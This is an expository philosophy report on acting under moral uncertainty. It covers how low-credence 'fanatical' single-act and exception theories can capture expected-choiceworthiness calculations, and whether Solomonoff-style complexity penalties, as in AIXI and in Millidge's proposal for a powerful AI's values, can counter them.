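# Fanatical Moral Theories: Keeping One Extreme Theory from Deciding Everything

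## Acting when unsure which moral theory is right

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, and a person can have it even when they know every relevant fact about a choice. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who knows that her £20 could buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

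Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over how to act when unsure what is right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question towards the end of the twentieth century, partly through the ethics of abortion, and the literature has grown a good deal since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

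Some philosophers deny that people need a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden argue, on different grounds, that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about the facts, but not on her beliefs about morality. MacAskill and his co-authors reply with an example. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value, but she finds the opposite view plausible too. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so ordering the foie gras seems to be a mistake of some kind, even if it turns out that animals don't matter. Anyone who accepts this needs a rule for the harder cases, where the theories favour different options.

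### Weighing theories by credence

The rule with the most support uses two quantities. Credence is how probable a person takes a theory to be, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an act, as a number. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, multiplies the two for each theory and adds up the results:

$$EC(a) = p_1 c_1(a) + p_2 c_2(a) + \dots + p_n c_n(a)$$

Here *a* is an act, *p₁* is the person's credence in the first theory, *c₁(a)* is the act's choiceworthiness on that theory, and so on for the other theories. The credences add up to 1. The person works out the sum for every act open to her and picks the act with the highest sum. Decision theorists treat gambles the same way, except that they use possible states of the world instead of moral theories.

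Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, work through a small case. Someone is deciding whether to eat meat. The meal is worth 10 units of welfare to her and costs the animal 100. On a theory that counts animal and human welfare equally, eating scores −100 + 10 = −90. On a theory that ignores animals, it scores 10. Abstaining scores 0 on both. She has a credence of 0.2 in the theory that counts animals and 0.8 in the one that doesn't, so the expected choiceworthiness of eating is

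0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = 8 − 18 = −10.

That is below 0, so she should abstain, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that eating is fine. People reason the same way when they leave alone mushrooms that are probably edible.

With credence *p* in the theory that counts animals, eating scores 10 − 100*p*, which drops below zero once *p* passes a tipping point of one in ten. If the animal's loss were a million units instead of a hundred, the same arithmetic would put the tipping point at one in 100,000. Somewhere between those two figures, most people will stop finding the result sensible. At the lower one, a theory that almost nobody believes would determine whether to eat the animal. This report uses "capture" for cases like this, in which a theory, or a group of theories, with little credence determines the choice.

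Acting on whichever theory has the highest credence, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory, would avoid all this, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake. Under this rule, the diner would eat the meat. The rule's verdict can also change when one theory is split into two versions. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, on which she should, and 40% in a theory on which she shouldn't. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, and she gives each of them 30%. Both forms still favour killing, but the 40% theory is now her favourite, so she must refrain. MEC doesn't have this problem, because two theories at 30% with the same scores contribute exactly as much as one theory at 60%.

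My Favourite Theory doesn't prevent capture either. In another of their cases, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Utilitarianism is the single theory she finds most likely, so under My Favourite Theory she must follow it, even though all 98 versions of prioritarianism agree that she should choose differently.

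Hänni and Popper give a more formal argument related to MEC. They take a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people, and put moral theories in the place of the people. Suppose that each theory's ranking of gambles satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the person's own ranking does too. Suppose also that she ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every theory does. Then her ranking must match a weighted sum of the theories' scores, with no negative weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it allows both MEC, which uses credences as the weights, and My Favourite Theory, which puts all the weight on one theory. Much of the argument about capture is about what the weights should be.

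### Putting theories on a common scale

The meat case was easy because both theories measured the diner's 10 units on the same scale. Often theories have no common scale. A theory's scores usually show only the relative sizes of the gaps between options, so we can move the zero or change the unit, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, without altering the theory. If we multiply the scores of the theory that ignores animals by ten, the theory is unchanged and still ranks eating above abstaining. But the sum becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−90) = 62, so this arbitrary change of unit reverses the decision, and the diner should now eat.

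A point on which two theories agree may not fix a single exchange rate between them. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which both hold that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug gives a patient nine more years, and the prioritarian takes the square root of a person's total years before counting them. For a patient of 16, the gain is 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. For a patient of 64, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.5. The exchange rate is therefore nine to one for the younger patient and nearly double that for the older one.

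The usual solution is normalisation, which rescales the theories' numbers so that none gains influence merely by using bigger ones. The table shows an example from the same book, in which two theories each have 50% credence, with the calculations added.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Expected score | Theory 2, rescaled | Expected score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
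| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

C wins on the raw numbers, even though it is the worst option on Theory 1. When both theories' scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 10, B wins by a wide margin because it is nearly the best option on each. Lockhart proposed equalising the range this way. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average, and the choice of method can change which option wins.

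The idea behind both versions is that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence. MacAskill and colleagues apply this idea only when there is no fact about how two theories' scores compare. When there is such a fact, they think it is wrong to equalise the stakes, because a theory on which little is at stake should keep its small numbers. By the same reasoning, a theory on which an enormous amount is at stake can keep its large ones. Normalisation therefore removes the advantage of an arbitrary unit, but it doesn't settle what to do about a theory on which far more really would be at stake.

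### Which theories are on the list

These sums cover every theory to which a person gives some credence above zero. Her prior is her set of credences before she meets a new argument or piece of evidence, and her posterior is her set of credences afterwards. Suppose the diner, whose credence that animals matter is 0.2, meets an argument that she would be twice as likely to find convincing if animals matter as if they don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, doubles the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, so her posterior is one third. Hänni and Popper argue that moral beliefs should change in this way, just as factual ones do. Philosophers disagree about what counts as evidence in ethics, which is a much harder question.

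Updating multiplies the credence a theory already has, so a theory that starts at zero stays there. This is a reason to give many theories at least some credence. MacAskill and colleagues think the view that one may never lie, whatever the consequences, is false, though they refuse to give it a credence of zero. They say that if everyone whose judgement they respected came to accept it after lengthy reflection, that would be a reason to take it seriously, and someone with zero credence in it could never become more confident. But the same policy also gives credence to some very peculiar theories.

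### Three routes to capture

A high-stakes theory, one on which the stakes are enormous, can influence a decision far out of proportion to its credence. The standard example, again from MacAskill and colleagues, is Doug, who can tell a lie that does someone mild harm and saves ten lives. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which lying scores +9.99. He gives 1% to an absolutist theory, and on one natural reading of that theory a lie is infinitely wrong. A hundredth of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so Doug must let ten people die. Lowering his credence to one in a billion makes no difference. *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (Ross 2006) was the first paper to raise this problem, which is mostly what philosophers writing on moral uncertainty mean by "fanaticism". Decision theorists also use the word for a property of decision rules. The problem can arise even when the stakes are finite,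 as in the example of the million-unit animal.

A theory can dominate a decision even if its total value is no greater than that of any respectable rival. For example, a single-act theory might place nearly all value on this diner ordering the soup at this table at 8:15 tonight. An ordinary theory spreads its value over many acts and occasions, so it has far less at stake in her order. Rescaling every theory to the same total does not remove the single-act theory's advantage, because that advantage comes from where the value sits.

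The remaining way for a theory to gain influence is prior hacking, which means adding many near-identical theories to the set. Suppose a person gives every theory on her list equal weight because she has no better way to assign it. With only the two theories from the meat case, eating scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40. Now add eighteen variants of the theory that ignores animals, each differing from the original only on some question that will never come up. The theory that counts animals is now one of twenty, and eating scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5. The verdict has flipped even though she has learnt nothing about animals. Sophie's two utilitarianisms caused no trouble under MEC because they divided a fixed credence between them, whereas each variant here increases the total credence in theories that ignore animals.

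Both single-act theories and near-copies appear in an August 2026 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge about which goal people should give to a very powerful AI system. Millidge argues that the system should protect the conditions under which moral thinking can continue, including a floor of welfare and rights for those who already matter morally, and that people should not try to settle on a final account of the good. The system should also spread its credence over many value systems and revise that spread no further than new moral evidence requires. He describes all of this as highly speculative.

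Millidge devotes one paragraph to what happens when such a system applies MEC. He assumes that the theories have already been normalised, and points out that a broad enough set might always include a theory that places almost all its value on one act at one time. He calls this a "fanatical" theory, so he means the single-act kind, whereas Ross meant the high-stakes kind. He suggests a complexity penalty, which gives a theory less weight the more information it takes to state. He models this on how AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, weighs possible environments. He also suggests measuring a theory's entropy, meaning how evenly its value is spread over the options, since a single-act theory would score close to zero. To counter prior hacking, he suggests a similarity discount, which gives theories less weight the more they resemble others in the set. He gives no formula for any of these.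 His only alternative to the complexity penalty is a smaller set of theories, which is open to the objection about starting at zero.

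## How a theory about a single act can take over a decision

Nobody seriously believes that nearly all value lies in one diner ordering the soup at 8:15 tonight. A person could leave that theory off her list, but to do so consistently she needs a rule about what counts as a moral theory. Under the most permissive rule, every function from outcomes to numbers counts as a moral theory. An outcome is everything that would be the case if someone performed a given act, and the number is the act's choiceworthiness.

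Under that rule, single-act theories are unavoidable. For any act open to a person, some function assigns 1 to the outcome of that act and 0 to the outcome of every alternative, and it is as much a function as utilitarianism is. A choice among 100 acts therefore involves at least 100 single-act theories.

### Moral theories as rankings of outcomes

The practical reason for being so permissive is that MEC needs a number for each act on each theory, and many moral theories don't come with numbers. A ban on breaking promises, for example, is not a measure of how good the world is. To "consequentialize" such a theory is to rewrite it as a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts about which acts are right. James Dreier's 1993 method counts whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. A world in which someone has broken a promise then ranks lower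 for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Seth Lazar consequentialized his own duty-based theory in 2017 so that he could apply decision theory to it when the facts of a case are uncertain.

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued that the method works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory. But some theories need a more flexible notion of value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe can break one promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Most people think Abe should keep his word. A ranking that only counts broken promises gives the wrong answer, because two are worse than one, so Abe's ranking has to differ from a bystander's. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes this approach as letting value depend on who is acting and when.

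Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, showed that the method has limits. He defines a theory of the good as a complete ranking of possible worlds, and he counts a moral theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one such ranking whose top available worlds are always the permitted ones. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: the same options are right whoever is choosing. Abe's special duty to his own promise violates this. Brown considers giving each person a separate ranking, but replies that there would then be no single thing, the good, for everyone to maximise.
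- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one permissible option. A theory of absolute rights violates this if the rights can conflict.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the second is never right when the first is also available. Brown's example of a violation is a rule permitting any act that produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being on offer. With worlds worth 100, 80 and 120, the bar is 96, so the 80 is wrong and the 100 is right. If a world worth 60 replaces the 120, the bar drops to 80 and the 80 becomes right, even though the 100 is still there.

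Brown doesn't discuss single-act theories, but they meet all three of Brown's conditions. The soup theory ranks every world in which the diner orders the soup at the top and ties all other worlds at the bottom. The ranking is the same whoever chooses. Every choice has at least one option ranked at least as high as every other, so dilemmas never arise. And a world with the soup beats a world without it in every choice that includes both. Brown's conditions exclude absolute rights and "good enough" rules, both of which have defenders, but allow the soup theory, because they restrict only the structure of a ranking and not what it can rank highly.

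A ranking also doesn't specify how far apart the options are, and MEC requires this information. Two theories can rank all the options in the same order, with the soup first, while one gives the soup 2% of all value and the other 99%.

In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, Hurley thinks the method's limits are much tighter than Brown does. He denies that it works even for Kantian ethics or Aristotelian virtue ethics. If he is right, the set of all functions includes every single-act theory but leaves out some of the most serious moral theories.

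### A choice among 100 acts

The following example and its arithmetic are invented. An official must award one grant to one of 100 applicants. Applicant A would save 150 lives, applicant X would save 50, and each of the other 98 would save 100. The official has 0.99 credence in an ordinary theory on which value is proportional to lives saved, and 0.01 credence in a single-act theory on which all that matters is that she funds X today. Each theory's values sum to 1 across the 100 applicants.

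| Grant goes to | Ordinary theory (credence 0.99) | Single-act theory (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015 | 0 | 0.01485 |
| X | 0.005 | 1 | 0.01495 |
| Any one of the other 98 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |

X wins, even though the official is 99% sure of a theory on which X is the worst of the 100 applicants. As a result, 100 people die whom A would have saved.

X can win even if her credence in the single-act theory is small. If *p* is that credence, X wins when *p* is more than 0.01 times (1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 1 in 101. The 0.01 is the gap between A and X on the ordinary theory, and it is small because that theory's value is divided among 100 applicants. With a million applicants and the same numbers of lives, the gap would be about one millionth, and a credence of just over one in a million would be enough for capture. If the ordinary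 theory instead gave A half of all its value and X only 0.005, *p* would have to reach about a third.

One could object that the 10,000 lives represented by the ordinary theory's 1 are a sum over 100 alternatives, only one of which can happen. The shares also depend on each theory having a real zero (what MacAskill and colleagues call ratio-scale measurement), and not every theory has one. Other ways of rescaling would move the tipping point.

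### Why the weights have to be unequal

The example contains one single-act theory, but the permissive rule allows one for every applicant. Suppose the official divides her 0.01 credence equally among all 100 single-act theories. Every applicant then gains 0.0001. A scores 0.01495 and X scores 0.00505, so A wins by 0.0099, the same lead it would have if the single-act theories contributed nothing. These equal gains cancel out however much credence the single-act theories have in total. If the official gave them 0.99 in total and the ordinary theory only 0.01, A would still win, by 0.01005 to 0.00995.

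Critics of Pascal's wager similarly argue that for every god who would reward belief, we can imagine another who would reward disbelief.

So a broad set of theories doesn't produce capture by itself. Let *q* be the total credence in single-act theories, and let *w* be the credence in the one for a given applicant. With *c* for choiceworthiness on the ordinary theory, X beats A only if

$$w_X - w_A > (1 - q)\,[c(A) - c(X)]$$

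With *q* at 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.0099, so X's theory needs about 99% of all the credence that the official gives to single-act theories. This condition is demanding, but it becomes much easier to meet as the number of options grows. With a million applicants, the difference need only be about one millionth, so X's theory would need roughly a hundred times the average share, or one ten-thousandth of the single-act credence. Giving every single-act theory exactly equal credence would still prevent capture, but a fairly mild departure from equality would be enough to allow it.

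Adding a theory that opposes X isn't enough to offset the one that favours X. Suppose the official adds a theory on which X is worth nothing and the other 99 applicants are equally good, and gives it 0.01 as well. The theory in favour of X adds 0.01 to X's score, but the new theory adds only about 0.0001 to A's because its value is divided among 99 applicants. X still wins, by 0.0149 to 0.0148. Unless theories can also assign negative values, only those that concentrate their value on the rival applicants can cancel the theory in favour of X.

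The weights could become unequal in several ways, most commonly because the list of theories is selective. Nobody lists a million single-act theories, or even a hundred. People consider the theories they think of or hear about, and the official may have heard an argument for X and none for the other 99. If she gives equal weight to 100 theories and 99 of them agree with the ordinary one, her credence in the single-act theory is 0.01, which is enough for capture.

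An adversary can also cause this on purpose. Applicant X has a motive to describe a theory on which funding X is all that matters, and only has to get the official to grant the theory a 1% chance of being true.

The prior itself can also create the inequality, even if nobody is biased or scheming. A complexity penalty favours single-act theories whose acts are easier to describe. "Fund the first applicant on the list" is shorter than "fund the applicant in 73rd place whose file is missing a page". If X's theory has half of all the single-act credence and A's has almost none, the official needs a total credence of only 0.02 in single-act theories for X to win, by 0.0149 to 0.0147. The penalty may well make single-act theories less likely as a group, but it also stops them from cancelling each other out.

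### Theories with one exception

Moral evidence, if there is such a thing, quickly reduces the credence of a pure single-act theory. The theory about X ranks all options equal in every other choice, so it is a poor guide to what people judge right on reflection. Suppose the official looks at 20 independent test cases, and in each one the ordinary theory gives a probability of 0.9 to the judgement people reach, while the single-act theory gives it 0.5. Each case then multiplies the odds in favour of the ordinary theory by 1.8. All 20 cases together multiply the odds by about 127,000, so odds that started at 99 to 1 end up above 12 million to 1.

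An exception theory avoids this. It agrees with an ordinary theory everywhere except in the present decision. An example is "Save as many lives as possible, but give today's grant to X." Both theories give every past judgement the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the two unchanged, even after twenty million test cases. They disagree only about the official's present case, where she has no settled judgement to check them against.

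Statisticians know the same problem as overfitting. Suppose five data points lie at (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (5, 5). The line *y* = *x* passes through all of them, and so does the curve

$$y = x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)(x-5)$$

because at each of the five points one of the brackets is zero. At *x* = 6 the line gives 6 and the curve gives 126. Multiplying the added term by some other number produces a curve that fits the data just as well and takes any value one likes at 6.

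Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known philosophical form in 1955. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Yet the two generalisations disagree about emeralds that nobody examines until after the date. Goodman pointed out that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". An official who wants to ban theories that single out today would face the same difficulty.

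Exception theories are more troublesome than the rival theories philosophers usually have in mind when they say that moral verdicts don't settle which theory is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a utilitarian who thinks acts are right because their outcomes are best with a believer who thinks they are right because God wills them, and who also thinks that God wills us to maximise pleasure over pain. They disagree about why acts are right but agree about which acts are right, so being unsure between them would not affect any of the official's grants.

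An exception theory seems to have less influence over the decision than a single-act theory. Suppose each theory's total of 1 has to cover 1,000 choices of this kind. The ordinary theory then has only 0.001 for today's applicants, and the gap between A and X shrinks to 0.00001. The single-act theory still assigns its whole total to X, so a credence of about 1 in 100,000 is enough for it to decide the choice. An exception theory that has the same numbers as the ordinary theory in the other 999 choices has only 0.001 left for X, so it still needs a credence of more than 1 in 101.

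But it could instead shrink the ordinary theory's numbers to a hundredth of their size in each of the other choices and put the remaining 99% of its value on X. It would still rank the options in those choices the same way, so its verdicts there would be the same. Evidence about which act is right doesn't show how much is at stake, so a record made up only of verdicts doesn't count against this version, and it needs about as little credence as the single-act theory to take over the decision.

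### Restricting the set

If a permissive rule lets these theories in, the obvious remedy is a stricter rule. One candidate is universalisability, closely associated with R. M. Hare, which requires anyone who judges an act right to judge the same of any act with exactly the same general features, whoever is involved. A theory that names this official, applicant X and today's date fails this requirement.

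*Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (Baumann 2025), discusses a kind of theory closely related to single-act theories. Benjamin Sachs suggested in 2010 that a non-consequentialist could reproduce any theory's verdicts by writing a separate command for each case, such as "DON'T kill Jones". Baumann objects that such a list is barely recognisable as a moral theory, because moral principles have to apply to more than one situation and can't name particular people.

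A principle can easily pick out a single case without using names. Baumann borrows a method from Shelly Kagan, which is to describe a type of situation in so much detail that only one real situation fits it. For example, "Any official who has exactly 100 applicants, works on the third floor and spilled coffee on the ninth file must fund the applicant whose file it was" contains no names and in principle applies to everybody. Baumann accepts that such formulations are, strictly speaking, principles. John Rawls was right to want to rule out "rigged definite descriptions" along with proper names, but there is no formal test for whether a description is rigged.

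A ban on exceptions would exclude too much. W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, held that we have several "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises, each of which decides what we should do unless another outweighs it. Baumann notes that this helps anyone trying to reproduce another theory's verdicts. If the verdicts require it, they can say that promise-keeping outweighs the other duties in one case but not in the next. An exception theory could therefore consist entirely of familiar duties, with the exception built into their weights, and it would have the same form as Ross's own theory.

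One might instead require a theory to explain its verdicts, as Baumann does. On his account, a moral theory must say both which acts are right and what makes them right, so a bare list of commands doesn't qualify. But such explanations are easy to construct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that works with almost any account of what makes acts right. If the account is that God wills them, for example, one can add the assumption that God wills exactly the acts one has in mind. "God wills that the grant go to X" then explains the single-act theory's verdict. Baumann doubts that every explanatory principle is flexible enough for this. For example, if acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, and the principle specifies who those people are, it already settles too many cases. But someone who wants to rescue a single-act theory needs only one principle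 that is flexible enough.

That leaves plausibility, which these philosophers already rely on. Portmore's claim, for instance, covers only plausible theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who consequentialize in earnest don't accept a ranking merely because it produces the verdicts they want. They revise their judgements about which outcomes rank higher and which acts are morally better in light of each other until the two cohere, and this process would rule out the theory about X.

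Excluding implausible theories would mean rounding low credences down to zero, where they have to stay, even though credence is already supposed to measure how plausible a theory is. The cut-off would also have to be quite high. A cut-off of one in a thousand would not help the official, because her credence in the single-act theory is ten times that. A cut-off of one in fifty would exclude the theory, but also the absolutist view of lying to which Doug gave 1%, which some people take seriously.

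The requirement of generality would also give no credence from the start to the view of moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy, who deny that morality depends on general principles at all. Limiting how finely a principle can describe its cases seems closer to what we want, but any fixed limit would be arbitrary. If nine conditions are acceptable, it is hard to see why a tenth should reduce a theory's credence to zero instead of just lowering it, as a complexity penalty would.

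## The view that complicated theories should get less weight

If every theory keeps some credence, but less the harder it is to state, nobody has to decide which theories to ban. The principle about the official who spilled coffee on the ninth file can stay on the list. Each condition in it, the tenth as much as the ninth, lowers its weight a little.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace this approach to two old principles. Epicurus held that we should keep every theory that fits the observations. On the usual reading of Occam's razor, we should keep only the simplest. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. It might really be three, with the watch running two hours slow, or a friend might have set it forward three hours as a joke. Both explanations fit, but if they deserved as much belief as the simple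 explanation that it is one o'clock, watches would be useless. It seems better to keep the odd explanations but give them very little weight. Doing this for every possible theory requires a general measure of how much it takes to state each one.

### Measuring complexity by the shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object:

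$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \text{length}(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here *x* is the object, written as a string of symbols, *p* is a program, and *U* is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program.

In the programming language C, a loop that prints a million 9s in a row takes about 35 characters, or 280 bits. A million random digits have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so a program that prints them has to contain the digits themselves. At about 3.3 bits per digit, that program is about 3.3 million bits long. Going from a thousand digits to a million adds three characters to the first program but makes the second about a thousand times longer.

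Almost all long strings are like the random one. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than *k* bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The same goes for functions from outcomes to numbers, so if every such function counts as a moral theory, nearly all moral theories are patternless tables that nobody could write down.

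The conditional version, *K*(*x*|*y*), is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y* as input. If *y* is a long novel and *x* is the same novel with one word changed, *K*(*x*) is very large and *K*(*x*|*y*) is tiny. The exact values depend on the programming language, but switching between any two given languages changes them by at most a fixed amount.

### Solomonoff's prior

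In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to turn these lengths into probabilities. A hypothesis whose program is ℓ bits long gets the weight

$$w = 2^{-\ell}$$

so one extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand.

The weights can only serve as credences if they add up to no more than 1. If every string of bits counted as a program, the sum would be infinite, because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, each with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each length would contribute 1. The solution is to use a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. The total for a prefix-free code can never be larger than 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. If you toss a fair coin for each bit until the tosses spell out a program, the chance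 of getting a particular program of *n* bits is 2⁻ⁿ. No sequence of tosses can spell out two programs, because one of them would have to begin with the other, so the chances can't add up to more than 1.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the halving from the assumption that all programs are equally likely. Suppose that some program of 100 bits runs the world, and give every string of 100 bits the same probability. Some of these programs use only their first 60 bits. The other 40 can be anything, so about a trillion strings do the same thing. A program that uses all 100 bits has only one string. The simpler behaviour is therefore about a trillion times more probable.

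Some penalty on length is also unavoidable once the list of hypotheses is infinite, because equal weights would all have to be zero. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so weights that add up to 1 have to shrink towards zero as programs get longer, though people can disagree about how fast.

If a computable process produces a series of observations, a predictor that uses this prior provably makes a limited total error, however long it runs. On a standard measure, Rathmanner and Hutter put the limit at *K* × ln 2, or about 0.7*K*, where *K* is the complexity of the process. The predictor learns simple processes faster than complicated ones. No comparable theorem shows that simple moral theories are more likely to be true, so someone who extends the prior to ethics needs a separate reason for thinking so.

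### How AIXI chooses an act

AIXI combines Solomonoff's prior with a rule for action. It interacts with an unknown environment in cycles. In each cycle it acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the simplest version into a single formula, which is easier to read as two. The first gives the weight of a complete history *h*, meaning everything AIXI does and receives from its first cycle to its last:

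$$W(h) = \sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second uses these weights to pick the current action:

$$\text{best } a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_T} \sum_{e_T} W(h)\,[r_t + \dots + r_T]$$

A possible environment is a program *q* of length ℓ(*q*), which the universal machine *U* runs with the agent's actions as input. It fits *h* if it would answer the actions in *h* with exactly the observations and rewards in *h*. The current cycle is *t* and the last one is *T*. In cycle *t*, the action is *aₜ*, the environment returns *eₜ*, and *rₜ* is the reward contained in *eₜ*. Together the formulas describe five steps:

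1. AIXI considers every program that could turn its actions into observations and rewards.
2. It gives each program the weight 2 to the power of minus its length.
3. It drops any program whose output differs from what it has seen so far. Every *h* begins with what has already happened, so the first formula leaves such programs out, and this does the work of Bayes' rule. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.
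4. For each possible future, it adds up the weights of the programs that would produce that future and multiplies the result by the total reward still to come, which is the part in square brackets.
5. It picks the action with the highest expected total. The maximums and sums alternate because AIXI will see each observation before it chooses its next action.

Here is a small invented example. AIXI has one cycle left and can press a left or a right button. Two programs fit everything it has seen. The first is 20 bits long, and in it the left button always pays 1 and the right button 0. The second is 30 bits long and has behaved identically until now, but in the last cycle the payments swap. The first program has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the left button has an expected reward of 1,024/1,025 and AIXI presses it. Past observations can't tell the two programs apart, so the ten extra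 bits settle the matter. (If the longer program paid 2,000 for the right button, AIXI would press that one, so the penalty only helps if the rewards stay within a fixed range.)

### What an exception costs

Millidge proposes treating moral theories in the same way. He compares the theories that capture MEC to overfitted hypotheses about the physical world, which match reality up to some point and then diverge. The 30-bit program is one such hypothesis, and the exception theory is its moral counterpart. Under the penalty, a theory's credence is proportional to 2 to the power of minus its complexity, and the rest of MEC is unchanged.

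An exception theory has to contain everything in the theory it copies, plus a description of the exception. In the example of the official with 100 grant applicants, picking out the official among eight billion people takes about 33 bits, and picking out one applicant among 100 takes about 7. So "when this official chooses, all value lies in funding X" takes about 40 bits, even without the date or the instruction to make an exception. Those 40 extra bits divide the theory's weight by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion (10¹²).

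On the ordinary theory, applicant A leads X by 0.01 when each theory's values add up to 1. An exception theory can give X at most its whole value of 1. At a trillionth of the ordinary theory's weight, that adds about 0.000000000001 to X's score, so A's lead is about ten billion times larger. If each theory's value has to cover 1,000 such choices, A's lead shrinks to 0.00001, which is still about ten million times larger than what the exception theory can add.

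Adding options made capture easier because it diluted the ordinary theory's value, but it also makes an exception longer to state. With a million applicants instead of 100, A's lead is 10,000 times smaller. Picking out X takes 20 bits instead of 7, which reduces the exception theory's weight by the same factor. In general, singling out one of *n* options takes about log₂ *n* bits, which divides the weight by *n*, and the ordinary theory's lead is also roughly proportional to 1/*n*. The two effects cancel, and the margin of ten billion comes from the 33 bits that identify the official. This may be the best argument for the penalty, because a fixed cut-off on credence would have to become stricter each time the number of options grew.

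A typical option takes log₂ *n* bits to describe, but some take far fewer. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a similar effect in prediction. After a long run of 1s, Solomonoff's method gives a slightly higher probability to a change after exactly 1,000,000 of them than after 982,093, because the first number takes fewer bits to state. Likewise, "the first applicant on the list" might take only 5 bits, however long the list is. With a trillion applicants, A's lead over the first applicant could be as small as a trillionth. An exception in favour of the first applicant would take about 38 bits, giving it a weight of nearly four trillionths, enough for capture. The penalty is weakest when there are very many options and the exception favours one that is easy to describe.

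This view does deal well with disguised exceptions. Tests of a theory's form fail because someone can hide an exception in a rigged description, in the weights of Ross's duties, or in an assumption about what God wills. Hiding the exception doesn't make the theory much shorter, because the program still has to contain enough information to single out the present case, whichever part of the theory does so. Sachs's list of separate commands also loses most of its weight, because the list grows with every case it covers, while a principle stays the same length.

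The word "now" doesn't give a theory a short way to state an exception either. A theory on which the third applicant should get the grant "now" favours that applicant on every occasion, since each occasion is "now" when it arrives. The official's past judgements count against that. When an applicant invents a theory in his own favour, the official no longer has to give it a 1% chance of being right, because its length determines its weight.

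### What the program would have to describe

Someone applying the penalty must first choose what the program is supposed to produce, because a moral theory is not a string of digits. The program could, for example, produce a value function, which takes the description of an outcome and returns a number, or a rule that takes a set of options and returns the permitted ones.

Theories can look more or less simple depending on whether we measure them as programs for verdicts or as value functions. As a program for verdicts, Brown's rule that permits any act producing at least 80% of the greatest available well-being is hardly longer than a rule requiring the greatest amount. But it can't be written as a value function, because no single ranking of worlds generates its verdicts, so its length on that measure is undefined. "Keep your promises" is also a short rule for verdicts, but its value function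 is longer because it has to take account of who is acting and when. Measuring value functions therefore tends to favour consequentialist theories.

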